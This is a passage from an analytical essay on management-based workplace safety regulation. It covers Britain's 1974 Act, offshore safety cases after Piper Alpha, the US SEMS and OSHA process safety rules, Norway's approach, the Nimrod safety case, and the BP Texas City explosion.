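The test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road gave way. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

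Suppose the ammonia depot were in Britain and, without a breakaway coupling, had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fatal leak. Over the coupling's ten-year life, that is about a 1 in 100 chance. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the coupling is worth about £20,000, so the depot would have to buy one if it cost £3,000. A £50,000 redesign with the same effect would cost more than its benefit is worth. The depot might still have to carry it out, because an employer can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit, and the courts have set no fixed multiple. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

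This duty partly makes up for the lack of prior approval. A company gains little by writing an undemanding safety policy, because the court judges its conduct against what was reasonably practicable, not against the policy. British law does require a regulator's acceptance in advance for a few especially dangerous activities, as it has for offshore platforms since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

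General duties have the drawback of being vague. The TUC had told the committee that they are harder to enforce than specific ones, and Braithwaite later made a similar complaint about "true and fair" accounts. Officially approved codes of practice reduce the problem, because an employer that has ignored one must show that it met the duty in some other way.

Employers with five or more staff must also have a written safety policy that sets out who is responsible for what, and must show it to their employees. The committee had suggested a threshold of ten. Since the 1990s, regulations implementing a European directive have also required employers to assess their risks. Unlike the 1974 duty, this requirement is management-based regulation in the strict sense.

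Parliament departed most clearly from the committee's recommendations on safety representatives. The committee wanted only a general duty to consult workers, which it admitted would be hard to enforce. Regulations made in 1977 instead let recognised unions appoint representatives, who can inspect the workplace, investigate complaints and require the employer to set up a safety committee. Since 1996 employers have also had to consult workers outside this union system, but those workers' representatives have weaker powers.

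Inspectors gained the power to issue two kinds of notice. An improvement notice orders an employer to correct a breach by a certain date. A prohibition notice stops an activity that carries a risk of serious injury, immediately if necessary, without the inspector having to wait for an accident or go to court first. The committee had found prosecution too slow to fix known dangers and the fines too small to deter large firms. It wanted to reserve prosecution for "flagrant, wilful or reckless" offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury. Today the courts can impose unlimited fines and, for some offences, up to two years in prison. The resulting system resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite later described.

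### Where self-regulation worked

Some of the best evidence on voluntary effort predates the Act. The government had encouraged factories to set up joint safety committees since 1927, but Sirrs reports that a 1964 survey found fewer committees in the largest firms than in 1956. In 1966 the government threatened to make committees compulsory, and by 1969 the number of factories with one had risen 63 percent, from 5,826 to 9,487.

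The threat of a law seems to have led employers to set up safety committees when decades of encouragement had not, although the figures don't show whether the new committees did anything useful. The Robens committee knew these figures and still recommended against making safety committees compulsory. It accepted part of the employers' argument, that safety committees work only if both sides want them.

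Coal mining had gone further. Miners had been able to appoint their own inspectors since 1872, and in 1970 these inspectors made more than 5,500 inspections of coal mines. The committee found that managers and state inspectors worked closely with them. Its other examples of success came mostly from big companies, such as Esso's refinery at Fawley and British Leyland's car plant at Longbridge, where accidents had fallen sharply after a planned safety programme. Companies with good results are the most likely to show them to a committee, so these cases show that such results were possible, but they may not have been typical.

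Later research gives some support to union involvement. Using a 1990 national survey of British workplaces, the economists Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl found that injuries were less common where unions appointed all the worker representatives on a safety committee than where managers alone decided on safety. Representatives backed by a union can probably press complaints with less fear for their jobs. But workplaces with strong unions differ in other ways, and a survey taken at one time can't show that the committees caused the lower injury rate.

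This matters more now because union membership has roughly halved since its peak in 1979. Many workplaces therefore lack the only insiders with legal powers to check what management does.

Small firms have always fitted the model badly. They were the worst at reporting accidents in the 1960s, and few can afford a safety specialist. The self-employed are an extreme case because they have little or no management system. *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), HSE's annual statistical report, puts their rate of fatal injury at work over the past five years at about three times that of employees. The self-employed are more common in dangerous trades such as farming and building, but their rate is also generally higher within each main industry.

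### Deaths since 1974

Deaths at work have fallen a long way since the Act. The latest count, from HSE (2026), is provisional.

| Year | Deaths in work accidents | Who is counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 651 | Employees only |
| 1981 | 495 | All workers |
| 2005/06 | 217 | All workers |
| 2025/26 | 126 | All workers |

The committee's figure of about 1,000 deaths a year came from a different set of statistics, so the drop to 651 does not reflect four years of progress. The 2025/26 total equals 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers and is the lowest annual number on record outside the pandemic years, although the rate has been falling more slowly in recent years.

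The Act can't be credited with all of this decline, because deaths were falling long before it. The factory death rate fell by about 2 percent a year between the 1900s and the 1960s, and the number of deaths among all workers has fallen by about 3 percent a year since 1981. The later decline might be faster only because workers moved out of mines and factories and into offices, which affects the figure for all workers but not the one for factories alone.

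Suppose 40 percent of workers have dangerous jobs, with 4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, and the rest have safer jobs, with 0.5. The average is 1.9. If the share of workers in dangerous jobs falls to 20 percent, the average falls to 1.2, a drop of 37 percent, without any job becoming safer. The real gaps between industries are wider. In 2025/26 the rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing was 8.09, about 22 times the average for all industries.

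International comparisons don't isolate the law's effect either, because Britain's good position predates the Act. The Robens committee noted in 1972 that Britain compared well with most industrial nations, and HSE concluded this year, after comparing it with 35 other countries, that it remains one of the safest places to work. Parliament also changed the law for almost everyone at once, which left no similar group of British workers under the old system. The Act plausibly saved lives, particularly among the millions it protected for the first time, but the national totals can't show how many.

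They also leave out disease, which kills far more people. HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer. In 2024 mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people. Many of them breathed in the fibres before the 1980s, so these deaths largely reflect the failings of the old system. In 1970 the chief inspector of factories had warned that failure to control such substances would be reaped as "a bitter harvest, not by us but by the next generation". Self-regulation is particularly weak against slow-developing diseases, because a company can expose its workers to a harmful substance for decades and may see nothing wrong in its own accident figures.

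### Inspection and prosecution now

HSE made roughly 13,000 planned inspections in 2024/25, only about one for every hundred of Britain's around 1.4 million businesses with employees. It concentrates on dangerous trades, while local councils inspect many of the lower-risk businesses. HSE also completed about 250 prosecutions that year, most of which ended in a conviction. In *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, Bridges interprets HSE's latest annual report as a warning to employers whose occupational health services fall short.

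The Robens committee expected inspectors to be scarce and designed its system accordingly. Tombs and Whyte argue that this makes the system fragile because it relies on the state to step in where a company fails to regulate itself, so cuts to the inspectorate can undermine it without any change to the law.

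## Offshore oil: safety cases after Piper Alpha and management systems after Deepwater Horizon

Britain requires a regulator to accept an offshore operator's safety arrangements in advance, a rule adopted after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The United States also made offshore operators run safety management systems after a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, but it did not require a regulator to accept them. Norway's system, a third design, gives trade unions a larger role.

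### The permit system on Piper Alpha

Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha, had a procedure for the situation that started the fire. Anyone repairing equipment needed a permit to work, a form that showed the control room what was out of service. On 6 July one permit covered repairs to a pump for condensate, a light and very flammable liquid. A separate permit covered the pump's relief valve, which workers had removed for testing, leaving a loosely fitted blank plate over the opening. The valve job was unfinished when the shift ended. The supervisor returned the permit to the control room without telling the operating staff, and nobody mentioned the valve at the handover or in the log.

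Later that evening the other condensate pump failed. Control room staff knew only about the pump repair, so they put the spare pump back into service. Condensate leaked from the plate and ignited. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarizes the public inquiry's findings, notes that the two permits did not refer to each other and that staff had probably filed them in different rooms. Smoke killed 81 people in the living quarters while they waited for instructions.

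Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had expected it to be about hardware. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, he quickly realised that every issue involved the management of safety. Staff routinely ignored the permit procedure. They left out signatures and gas test results, and supervisors left permits on a desk instead of handing them over in person. The lead safety operator monitored the system and reported no problems. Managers never checked it independently. Because they heard of no problems, they assumed they "knew that things were going all right".

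Managers had heard a senior maintenance technician raise concerns about the permits at a headquarters meeting earlier that year. Nine months before the fire, a rigger had died in an accident that also involved a missing permit and a poor handover. Occidental was convicted and fined, but Cullen said in a 2018 speech that its corrective actions had no lasting effect on practice. Managers also had warnings, in reports from 1986, 1987 and 1988, of what a large gas fire would do to the platform. They had rejected fireproofing the structure as impractical.

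Government inspection had not made up for Occidental's failings. In the Commons debate on Cullen's report, recorded in Hansard (1990), the opposition spokesman Frank Dobson said the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. He quoted Cullen's description of them as "inadequately trained, guided and led". The department had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies. More inspectors might have helped, but Cullen's main criticism was that the department's system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

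### The safety case and what acceptance changed

The government accepted Cullen's 106 recommendations and carried out some of the main ones through the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. An operator must write a safety case for each installation, a written argument with evidence that the platform or rig is acceptably safe. The case has to show that the company has an adequate management system, including its own audits, and will reduce the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable, the standard of the 1974 Act. Cullen also wanted each case to cover a temporary refuge from fire and a means of escape.

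HSE, which took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, assesses the case and decides whether to accept it. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case. If the ammonia depot needed one, it would have to argue that its wheel chocks and couplings together made a serious leak unlikely enough, rather than just list them, and it could not open until HSE agreed.

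HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 officials had sent operators 588 "issue notes" setting out objections to their safety cases. Thirteen raised problems that the operator had to solve before HSE would accept the case, and the others raised problems that might prevent acceptance. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risks to the crew were tolerable, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

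In a sample of these notes, almost 45 percent concerned engineering, about 40 percent hazard analysis and only 15 percent management systems. This is surprising, because the reform began with a badly managed permit system. The likely reason is that an official can check a mooring design from an office but cannot tell from a document whether supervisors hand over permits in person. Much of what acceptance achieved directly may therefore have come from better equipment. Most of the managers interviewed for the evaluation disagreed and thought the biggest changes since Piper Alpha had been in attitudes, procedures and management systems, though they were describing their own companies.

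HSE also tried to estimate how many lives the changes would save, using the operators' risk calculations for thirteen installations. On one platform from 1978, the estimated chance of a worker dying in a given year was 3.9 in 1,000 before the planned improvements and 0.83 in 1,000 after them. The platform held 155 people, with about as many on leave at any time, so the expected number of deaths a year was roughly

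before: 310 × 0.0039 = 1.2

after: 310 × 0.00083 = 0.26

For all thirteen, expected deaths fell about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction.

There is good reason to be very cautious about these numbers. The thirteen crews made up about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, so if the other installations had been equally dangerous, the industry would have been losing about 50 people a year. That would equal the Piper Alpha death toll every three or four years, and actual deaths were lower. Either the sample was unusually dangerous or the starting estimates were too high. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable for errors that affect both figures, but undue optimism about repairs an operator had yet to make would affect only the "after" figure.

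The evaluation also could not separate the effects of the regulations from those of everything else that followed the disaster. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the remaining twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. The industry had spent an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations by the end of 1995.

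Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. More than a fifth of the sample believed that HSE wrote the cases. Confidence is a doubtful measure of success here, since Occidental's managers were also very confident before the Piper Alpha disaster.

### After acceptance

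HSE also audits operators once their installations are running. Blackmore (1995) wrote that these audits judge whether the people on an installation are as safe as they reasonably can be, so they are meant to test effectiveness. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected nearly 100 installations to see how operators maintained the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that many companies' own audits only checked whether staff followed procedures. Companies promised continuous improvement in many of their safety cases, but few had a formal way to achieve it.

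Equipment had also deteriorated after low oil prices in the 1990s led companies to cut staff and maintenance. Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that inspectors found the plant in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites. Mobile drilling rigs did better overall, but inspectors still worried about their refuge doors, refuge ventilation and the deluge systems that spray water on a fire, all problems that Piper Alpha had exposed.

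An industry representative told Offshore Technology that the installations were not unsafe, because otherwise HSE would have had a duty to shut them down. This argument is weak because the representative was treating the lack of a closure order as evidence of safety, much as Occidental had treated the lack of complaints. The industry did improve the condition of its plant in the two years after HSE published its findings.

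Offshore operators still have problems with permits and isolations. Isolation means closing off equipment and releasing the pressure before anyone opens it, and isolation failures are one of the main causes of offshore oil and gas leaks. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), an inspector says most operators have broadly adequate procedures but people do not follow them. HSE also found plant drawings that did not match the plant, and electronic systems that encouraged staff to copy and paste risk assessments. This is paper compliance at companies whose safety cases a regulator has accepted, in the same kind of task that went wrong on Piper Alpha.

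### The American rule

The crew of Deepwater Horizon plugged the Macondo well with cement, then tested the plug by lowering the pressure inside the well and watching whether it rose again. It rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a clear failure that should have warned them. In a 2018 speech, Cullen quoted the chief counsel of the national commission on the disaster, who found that the drillers began by assuming the cement had worked, then repeated the test and proposed explanations until they had convinced themselves.

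The Minerals Management Service's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2009) proposed a US rule on management systems ten months before the blowout. BOEMRE, the agency that replaced the Service, made a version of the rule compulsory in October 2010 through *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). The rule is usually known by its initials, SEMS, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) now administers it.

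The current text, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists seventeen elements. Many, such as hazard analysis, written operating procedures and a review of every change before it happens, resemble those in the process safety rule for chemical plants. Others require an operator to have a procedure for stopping unsafe work, specify who makes final decisions on the facility, and have a plan for employee participation and a way to report unsafe conditions. Before a job starts, the supervisor must go through its steps and hazards with the crew, and everyone must sign the analysis. If the same job recurs under unchanged conditions, the person in charge may decide that a new analysis is unnecessary.

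An operator must show its programme to BSEE on request, but BSEE does not have to accept it before work begins. The main outside check is an audit. SEMS II, a later revision, requires an accredited company to lead each audit and the lead auditor to be unaffiliated with the operator. The rest of the team can be the operator's own employees, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the auditing requirements for my SEMS program?*. The operator must then schedule corrections for any deficiencies the audit finds.

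The American audit therefore checks much of what British officials check before accepting a safety case, but at a later stage. A British operator must persuade an official that its precautions are good enough before it may operate, whereas an American operator can start with a poor hazard analysis and learn of the problem from an auditor or an accident. The rule's stated goal is "ensuring all personnel aboard a facility are complying" with the company's policies and procedures. That would cover the ignored permits on Piper Alpha, but it does little to address procedures that are themselves inadequate. The rule partly makes up for this by requiring managers to review at least once a year whether the system is "suitable, adequate and effective".

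American operators must also meet many fixed technical requirements, which limit how they can drill even if their management plan is weak. Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* calls the combination of management systems and fixed requirements BSEE's "hybrid" approach.

The SEMS rule also relies on a standard written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) explains that a new edition has no legal force until the government adopts it. The institute published a fourth edition in 2019, but BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed its adoption as a plan, along with new cybersecurity requirements and changes to the audits. The rule has become dated because it refers to a particular edition, even though management rules are supposed to age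 better than detailed precautions.

BSEE amended the rule's references to industry standards in June 2026. As of August, the rule still included the seventeen elements and the accredited auditors, and it still did not require acceptance. Another plan on the 2025 agenda would make future offshore rules expire after five years unless the government extended them, which could apply to a revised SEMS rule. BSEE has also proposed loosening some technical requirements. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* describes a proposal under which operators would provide the qualifications of independent well-control certifiers only on request, instead of having to submit them for review.

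### Norway's internal control

Norwegian rules mostly state what a safety measure has to achieve. Companies choose the method and must check their own compliance, an approach known as internal control. Norway does not use a British-style safety case, but the state approves the plan for developing an oil field, with advice from the safety regulator, and considers companies' competence when it awards licences.

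Norway differs from Britain and the United States mainly in the role of its unions. Employers, unions and the state discuss rules and safety problems together in permanent forums. In one project, the industry association worked with unions and the regulator to reduce leaks, and prepared lessons from past incidents for training on the platforms. The Norwegian government's *Follow-up of the HSE regime* cites researchers who found that this cooperation made regulation more legitimate and efficient, but warned that arrangements based on trust are vulnerable.

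Britain has been more cautious than Norway about unions offshore. Regulations from 1989 let all offshore workers elect safety representatives, whether or not they belong to a union. The energy secretary told the Commons in 1990 that Cullen rejected "the simplistic equation of union recognition and safety", while Dobson asked the industry to reverse sackings and blacklistings. A worker who fears being blacklisted is unlikely to report a supervisor for ignoring permits, so the Norwegian arrangement may help with a problem that safety cases handle badly.

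A weakness of the Norwegian system is that the regulator rarely uses formal sanctions. It prefers dialogue where it expects dialogue to work equally well, which fits the enforcement pyramid only if companies believe the regulator will eventually escalate. Union representatives on a 2017 working group questioned whether the regulator had enough authority and used its powers properly, particularly when it found the same problems repeatedly. The group as a whole still wanted to keep the system. An earlier expert review had also supported it, but asked for clearer and more detailed requirements on the risk of major accidents. In 2017 Norway's indicators for safety culture worsened and serious injuries increased, though one bad year is weak evidence about a system that had been running for decades.

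### Leaks, injuries and rare disasters

Britain's recent offshore record looks good in some respects. HSE (2022) counted four deaths in the ten years to 2021, but there were 91 releases of oil or gas in 2021, and HSE raised 752 cases of non-compliance with operators that year. The trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) reported in *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major release, but that injury rates had risen, with slips, trips and falls the most common cause. The newer figures in OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) come with a warning that nobody has validated them.

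The numbers of injuries and major leaks can move in opposite directions because they have different causes. A campaign about handrails may prevent many falls without making a relief valve any safer. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (2014) reviewed the lessons of Deepwater Horizon and called for companies to distinguish better between indicators for injuries and for major accidents. HSE had already found in its 2004–07 inspections that managers at many companies were watching injury data and neglecting early signs of a major accident.

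British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the old system would have produced one every 25 years on average, so that the chance of avoiding one in any year was 0.96. The chance of avoiding one in all 37 years from 1989 to 2025 would then be

0.96³⁷ ≈ 0.22

Even if the safety case had made no difference, the chance of the same clean record would have been more than one in five. The true rate before 1988 is unknown, and platforms and technology have changed since then.

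### The Nimrod Review

Safety cases spread well beyond oil, and some AI developers now write them. One of the worst known safety cases was for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the loss and reported in 2009.

The safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave as concluding that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* adds that Haddon-Cave considered the document virtually worthless as a safety tool and blamed the military's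 safety case regime for a culture of "paper safety".

A safety case makes this mistake easy because its author has to argue for a conclusion, and can collect evidence for it without looking hard for evidence against it. The drillers at Macondo reasoned the same way about their cement.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad one and does not discredit the method. Haddon-Cave's own later remarks support them. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he told a nuclear industry audience that building a safety case could be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude people brought to it. The defenders are partly right, since HSE's issue notes show that a sceptical official can find faults in a case and get an operator to fix them, or even to withdraw a rig.

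But if every failure is blamed only on the particular safety case, no accident could be evidence against the method. Its defenders need to show that regulators usually recognise a bad case before anyone gets hurt. Sujan (2016), a review of safety cases in several industries, cites studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators. Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, was still asking how researchers could obtain and judge such evidence. The evidence from HSE's offshore inspections is mixed. Officials caught weak mooring lines and unprotected escape routes, but they also accepted cases that promised continuous improvement, though few companies had any formal way to keep that promise.

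## US chemical plants: OSHA's process safety management rule

American chemical plants and refineries have had to run safety management systems since 1992, nearly two decades longer than offshore operators. Like offshore operators, they can start operating without a regulator accepting their hazard analyses. For much of that time, inspectors also seldom looked at these analyses, so the rule's history shows how companies handle such a duty when regulators mostly leave them alone.

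### Why OSHA wrote the rule

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then investigated American plants that made or used the same chemical, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which gives the agency's reasons for the rule. OSHA found that its standards dealt mainly with what workers breathe on an ordinary day and with the specifications of some equipment, and did not cover the precautions that prevent a large release. In 1985 a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people.

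After a round of special inspections, OSHA concluded that inspectors had to examine a plant's management as well as its equipment. It also concluded that detailed equipment standards tend to "freeze technology". Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, urged it to require a system for managing hazards instead. Then an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant killed 24 people in October 1989, and another at an Arco plant killed 17 in July 1990. OSHA proposed its rule that month. In November Congress ordered the agency to issue one and listed 14 minimum elements. The final rule also has 14 elements, but not exactly the same ones. For example, it includes compliance audits, which Congress had not mentioned.

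Industry played a large part in designing the rule. The American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice on managing process hazards in 1990, and the chemical manufacturers' association had produced a report on the subject for its members. Some large companies had probably adopted much of the system before the rule required it, which makes the rule's effect harder to measure.

### Following one new pump through the rule

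Suppose the ammonia depot is a wholesale terminal that holds enough ammonia to fall under the rule, and its managers want to install a bigger pump to fill trucks faster.

Before a team does the *process hazard analysis*, the depot must compile its *process safety information*, the written facts about the chemical, the process and the equipment. These include pipe diagrams and the reasons for the size of each relief valve, which opens to let out pressure before a pipe bursts. Using this information, the team might ask, for example, what happens if a driver shuts the truck's valve while the pump is running, and find that a relief valve protects the pipe. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) explains that a team must update the analysis at least every five years and that the employer must document what it did about each recommendation.

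The new pump triggers *management of change*. The depot can swap a part for an equivalent one without a review, but other changes to equipment, chemicals or procedures need a written review first. Suppose the relief valve can pass 60 gallons a minute, which was enough for the old pump, which delivered 50, but is too little for the new one, which delivers 100. The reviewer notices this and orders a larger valve.

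Installing the pump triggers more of the rule's requirements. The depot must check the safety record of any *contractors* it hires and warn them about the ammonia. Welding near the pipes requires a *hot work permit*. The depot then carries out a *pre-startup safety review* to confirm that the crew built what the engineers designed. It also rewrites its *operating procedures*, which it must certify as accurate every year, and gives the loaders *training* in them.

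*Mechanical integrity* covers maintenance in the years that follow. The depot must have written procedures for it. Each time someone tests the relief valve, the depot must record the date, the tester's name, the valve's serial number and the result.

Other elements apply to the whole site. Under *employee participation*, the depot must consult its workers about the hazard analysis and let them see it. It needs a procedure for *incident investigation* and an *emergency plan*. It cannot cite *trade secrets* to withhold information from the people who do the analysis, but it can make them sign confidentiality agreements. At least every three years, it must carry out a *compliance audit*, respond to each finding and document that it has corrected the deficiencies. Its own employees can do the audit, and it does not have to send OSHA the report.

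The elements depend on each other, so an omission in one can cause errors in others. Suppose the maintenance supervisor records the bigger pump as an ordinary replacement. Nobody checks the relief valve or updates the diagrams, and a few years later the hazard team works from diagrams that still show the old pump. An auditor who reads a sample of completed change reviews won't find the mistake, because this change was never reviewed. The auditor would have to go to the pump and compare it with the diagram.

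### Chemicals and sites outside the rule

The rule covers listed toxic and reactive chemicals above set quantities, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts oil and gas wells, remote sites that normally have no staff, and flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurised storage tanks. It also exempts retailers, so a supplier that sells its ammonia mostly to farmers can be exempt no matter how much it stores.

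Ammonium nitrate, another fertiliser, is not on the list. In April 2013 a stock of it exploded at a farm supplier in West, Texas, killing 15 people. OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption two years later, but a federal court overturned the change in 2016 because the agency had not first put it out for public comment.

The quantity limits also affect how companies order and store chemicals. OSHA suggests that a small business can stay below the threshold by ordering smaller, more frequent shipments or by spreading its stock around the site. Both reduce how much could escape at once. But more shipments mean connecting and disconnecting hoses more often, and a driver can pull away before the hose is disconnected.

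### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while faulty instruments showed the wrong level. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and spilled out of the top. The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers near the unit and injured 180 people.

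The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents but does not regulate companies, spent two years on the case. U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a refinery that had much of what the 1992 rule required, at least on paper:

| Element | What the refinery had | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating procedures | A written startup procedure | It lacked some necessary instructions, and operators routinely departed from it |
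| Management of change | A review of where trailers could stand | Staff did not apply it properly to the trailers near the unit |
| Mechanical integrity | A maintenance programme | The tower's level instruments did not work properly |
| Incident investigation | A system for investigating incidents | Earlier overfills of the tower did not lead to a fix |
| Compliance audits | Process safety audits in 2001 and 2004 | Serious weaknesses remained in 2005 |

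People at the refinery knew about some of the dangers. Several times since 1991, the site had considered removing its blowdown drums. OSHA cited one of them as unsafe in 1992, but later dropped the citation in a settlement. An internal audit in 2003 called the condition of the refinery's infrastructure "poor", and the site's key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone".

BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1998, and soon afterwards it ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 percent. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that audits and studies BP commissioned from 2002 revealed serious problems, and that executives in London saw them. She called BP's response "too little and too late", according to the Arizona Daily Star.

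So the routines for finding hazards worked to some extent at Texas City, but the company did not spend enough on fixing the hazards they found. Braithwaite wanted compliance directors to tell the state when a company refused to fix such problems, but the 1992 rule does not require this. It does require companies to correct the deficiencies their audits find, but OSHA had to inspect the site to discover that BP had not done so.

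At the Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel found "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" at all five, as Convenience Store News reported. Four of them had not exploded, which makes the criticism more credible because hindsight is less likely to have shaped the findings there. But it also means that a poor safety culture is little help in predicting when or where a disaster will happen.

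The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) did not think BP was the only company with these problems. It warned that after a long period without an accident, people can become complacent, let controls deteriorate and eventually "forget to be afraid".

### How low injury rates misled BP and OSHA

The panel's best-known finding, quoted by Izundu, is that BP had significantly improved personal safety, which covers things like falls and strains, and had mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe too.

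Many offshore managers made a similar mistake, and some arithmetic shows why it is easy to make. Suppose a refinery records 30 injuries a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of an explosion that injures 180 people. On average the explosion adds

0.02 × 180 = 3.6 injuries a year

but in 49 years out of 50 it adds none. If neglected maintenance doubles the risk of an explosion, the injury count will almost certainly look the same next year. If the company also prevents a few falls, the count will go down and managers may get a bonus for it.

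OSHA relied on the same numbers, sending its inspectors mainly to workplaces with high injury rates, so a refinery with few falls was unlikely to get a planned inspection of its process safety. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Board criticised this policy and faulted OSHA for failing to enforce the 1992 rule at plants like Texas City. OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, replied that the agency had made a great effort to direct its resources "to where we think we need to be", according to CBS News. His reply is hard to reconcile with OSHA's own later statement that refineries had had more fatal or catastrophic releases since 1992 than any other industry.

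### OSHA's refinery inspections

OSHA inspected refineries for compliance with the rule under a national programme that began in June 2007 and ran for four years. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) lists the five elements of the rule that led to the most citations: process safety information, hazard analysis, operating procedures, mechanical integrity and management of change.

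Some of the violations were physical dangers. Inspectors found relief valves that were missing, too small or set to open at the wrong pressure. They also found emergency shutoff valves placed where closing them would endanger an operator, and one bypass valve that an operator could reach only by crawling across a pipe rack.

Others were in the paperwork but could still be dangerous. Many refineries had out-of-date diagrams, and some had equipment whose tags did not match the drawings. Both the next hazard analysis and the mechanic deciding which valve to close rely on those drawings.

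One of the main reasons refineries were cited over hazard analysis was that they had no working system for resolving their teams' recommendations. One team had recommended studying how a higher flow through a crude oil unit would affect the relief system, but nobody had done so. Many recommendations were over five years old, although the rule requires a new team to update the analysis every five years.

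Nearly all the refineries had done the required review of human factors, meaning how well equipment and tasks suit workers. Most human factors citations went to refineries that had done the review but missed specific problems, such as more simultaneous alarms than an operator could follow. Nearly all the refineries would have passed a compliance audit that checked only whether the review existed.

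These refineries had been under the rule for 15 years when the programme began. The citations are good evidence that a duty to manage hazards had not been enough without inspection. They are weaker evidence of how common each fault was, because inspectors find more of the faults they look for and those that are easy to prove. They also can't show whether refineries would have been even worse without the rule.

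A disaster and heavy penalties did not guarantee repairs either. In 2009 OSHA proposed fining BP $87 million, mostly because the company had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), written for the explosion's twentieth anniversary, says the Board referred back to Texas City when it investigated a fatal fire at another refinery, BP-Husky in Toledo, Ohio.

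### California's duty to assess safety culture

In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers, who all survived, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment after the fire. Chevron's own specialists had recommended closer inspection of pipes at risk from this kind of corrosion, but the refinery had not done this on the section that failed.

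California runs its own workplace safety agency, and in 2017 it brought in a stricter rule for refineries. Refineries must review how their equipment can corrode or crack, and must look for ways to remove a hazard before they rely on an alarm or a procedure. They must also assess their own safety culture, which the federal rule does not require. The first assessment was due within 18 months, and refineries must repeat it at least every five years.

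The assessment must cover how well the refinery's hazard reporting works and how managers respond to reports. It must also check that bonus schemes do not discourage people from reporting, and that safety takes priority when a process is going wrong. Workers' representatives take part, and the refinery manager must sign the assessment report and the plan for acting on it.

California's inspectors can check whether a refinery did the assessment, whether workers took part and whether managers did what they promised. They do not have to judge whether the refinery's culture is good, so they avoid the difficulty the FAA had with judging airlines' safety cultures. But the refinery is still assessing itself, and a manager who expects to sign the report has a reason to prefer mild questions. The duty would probably have helped at Texas City only if the results had reached someone able to overrule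 budget decisions.

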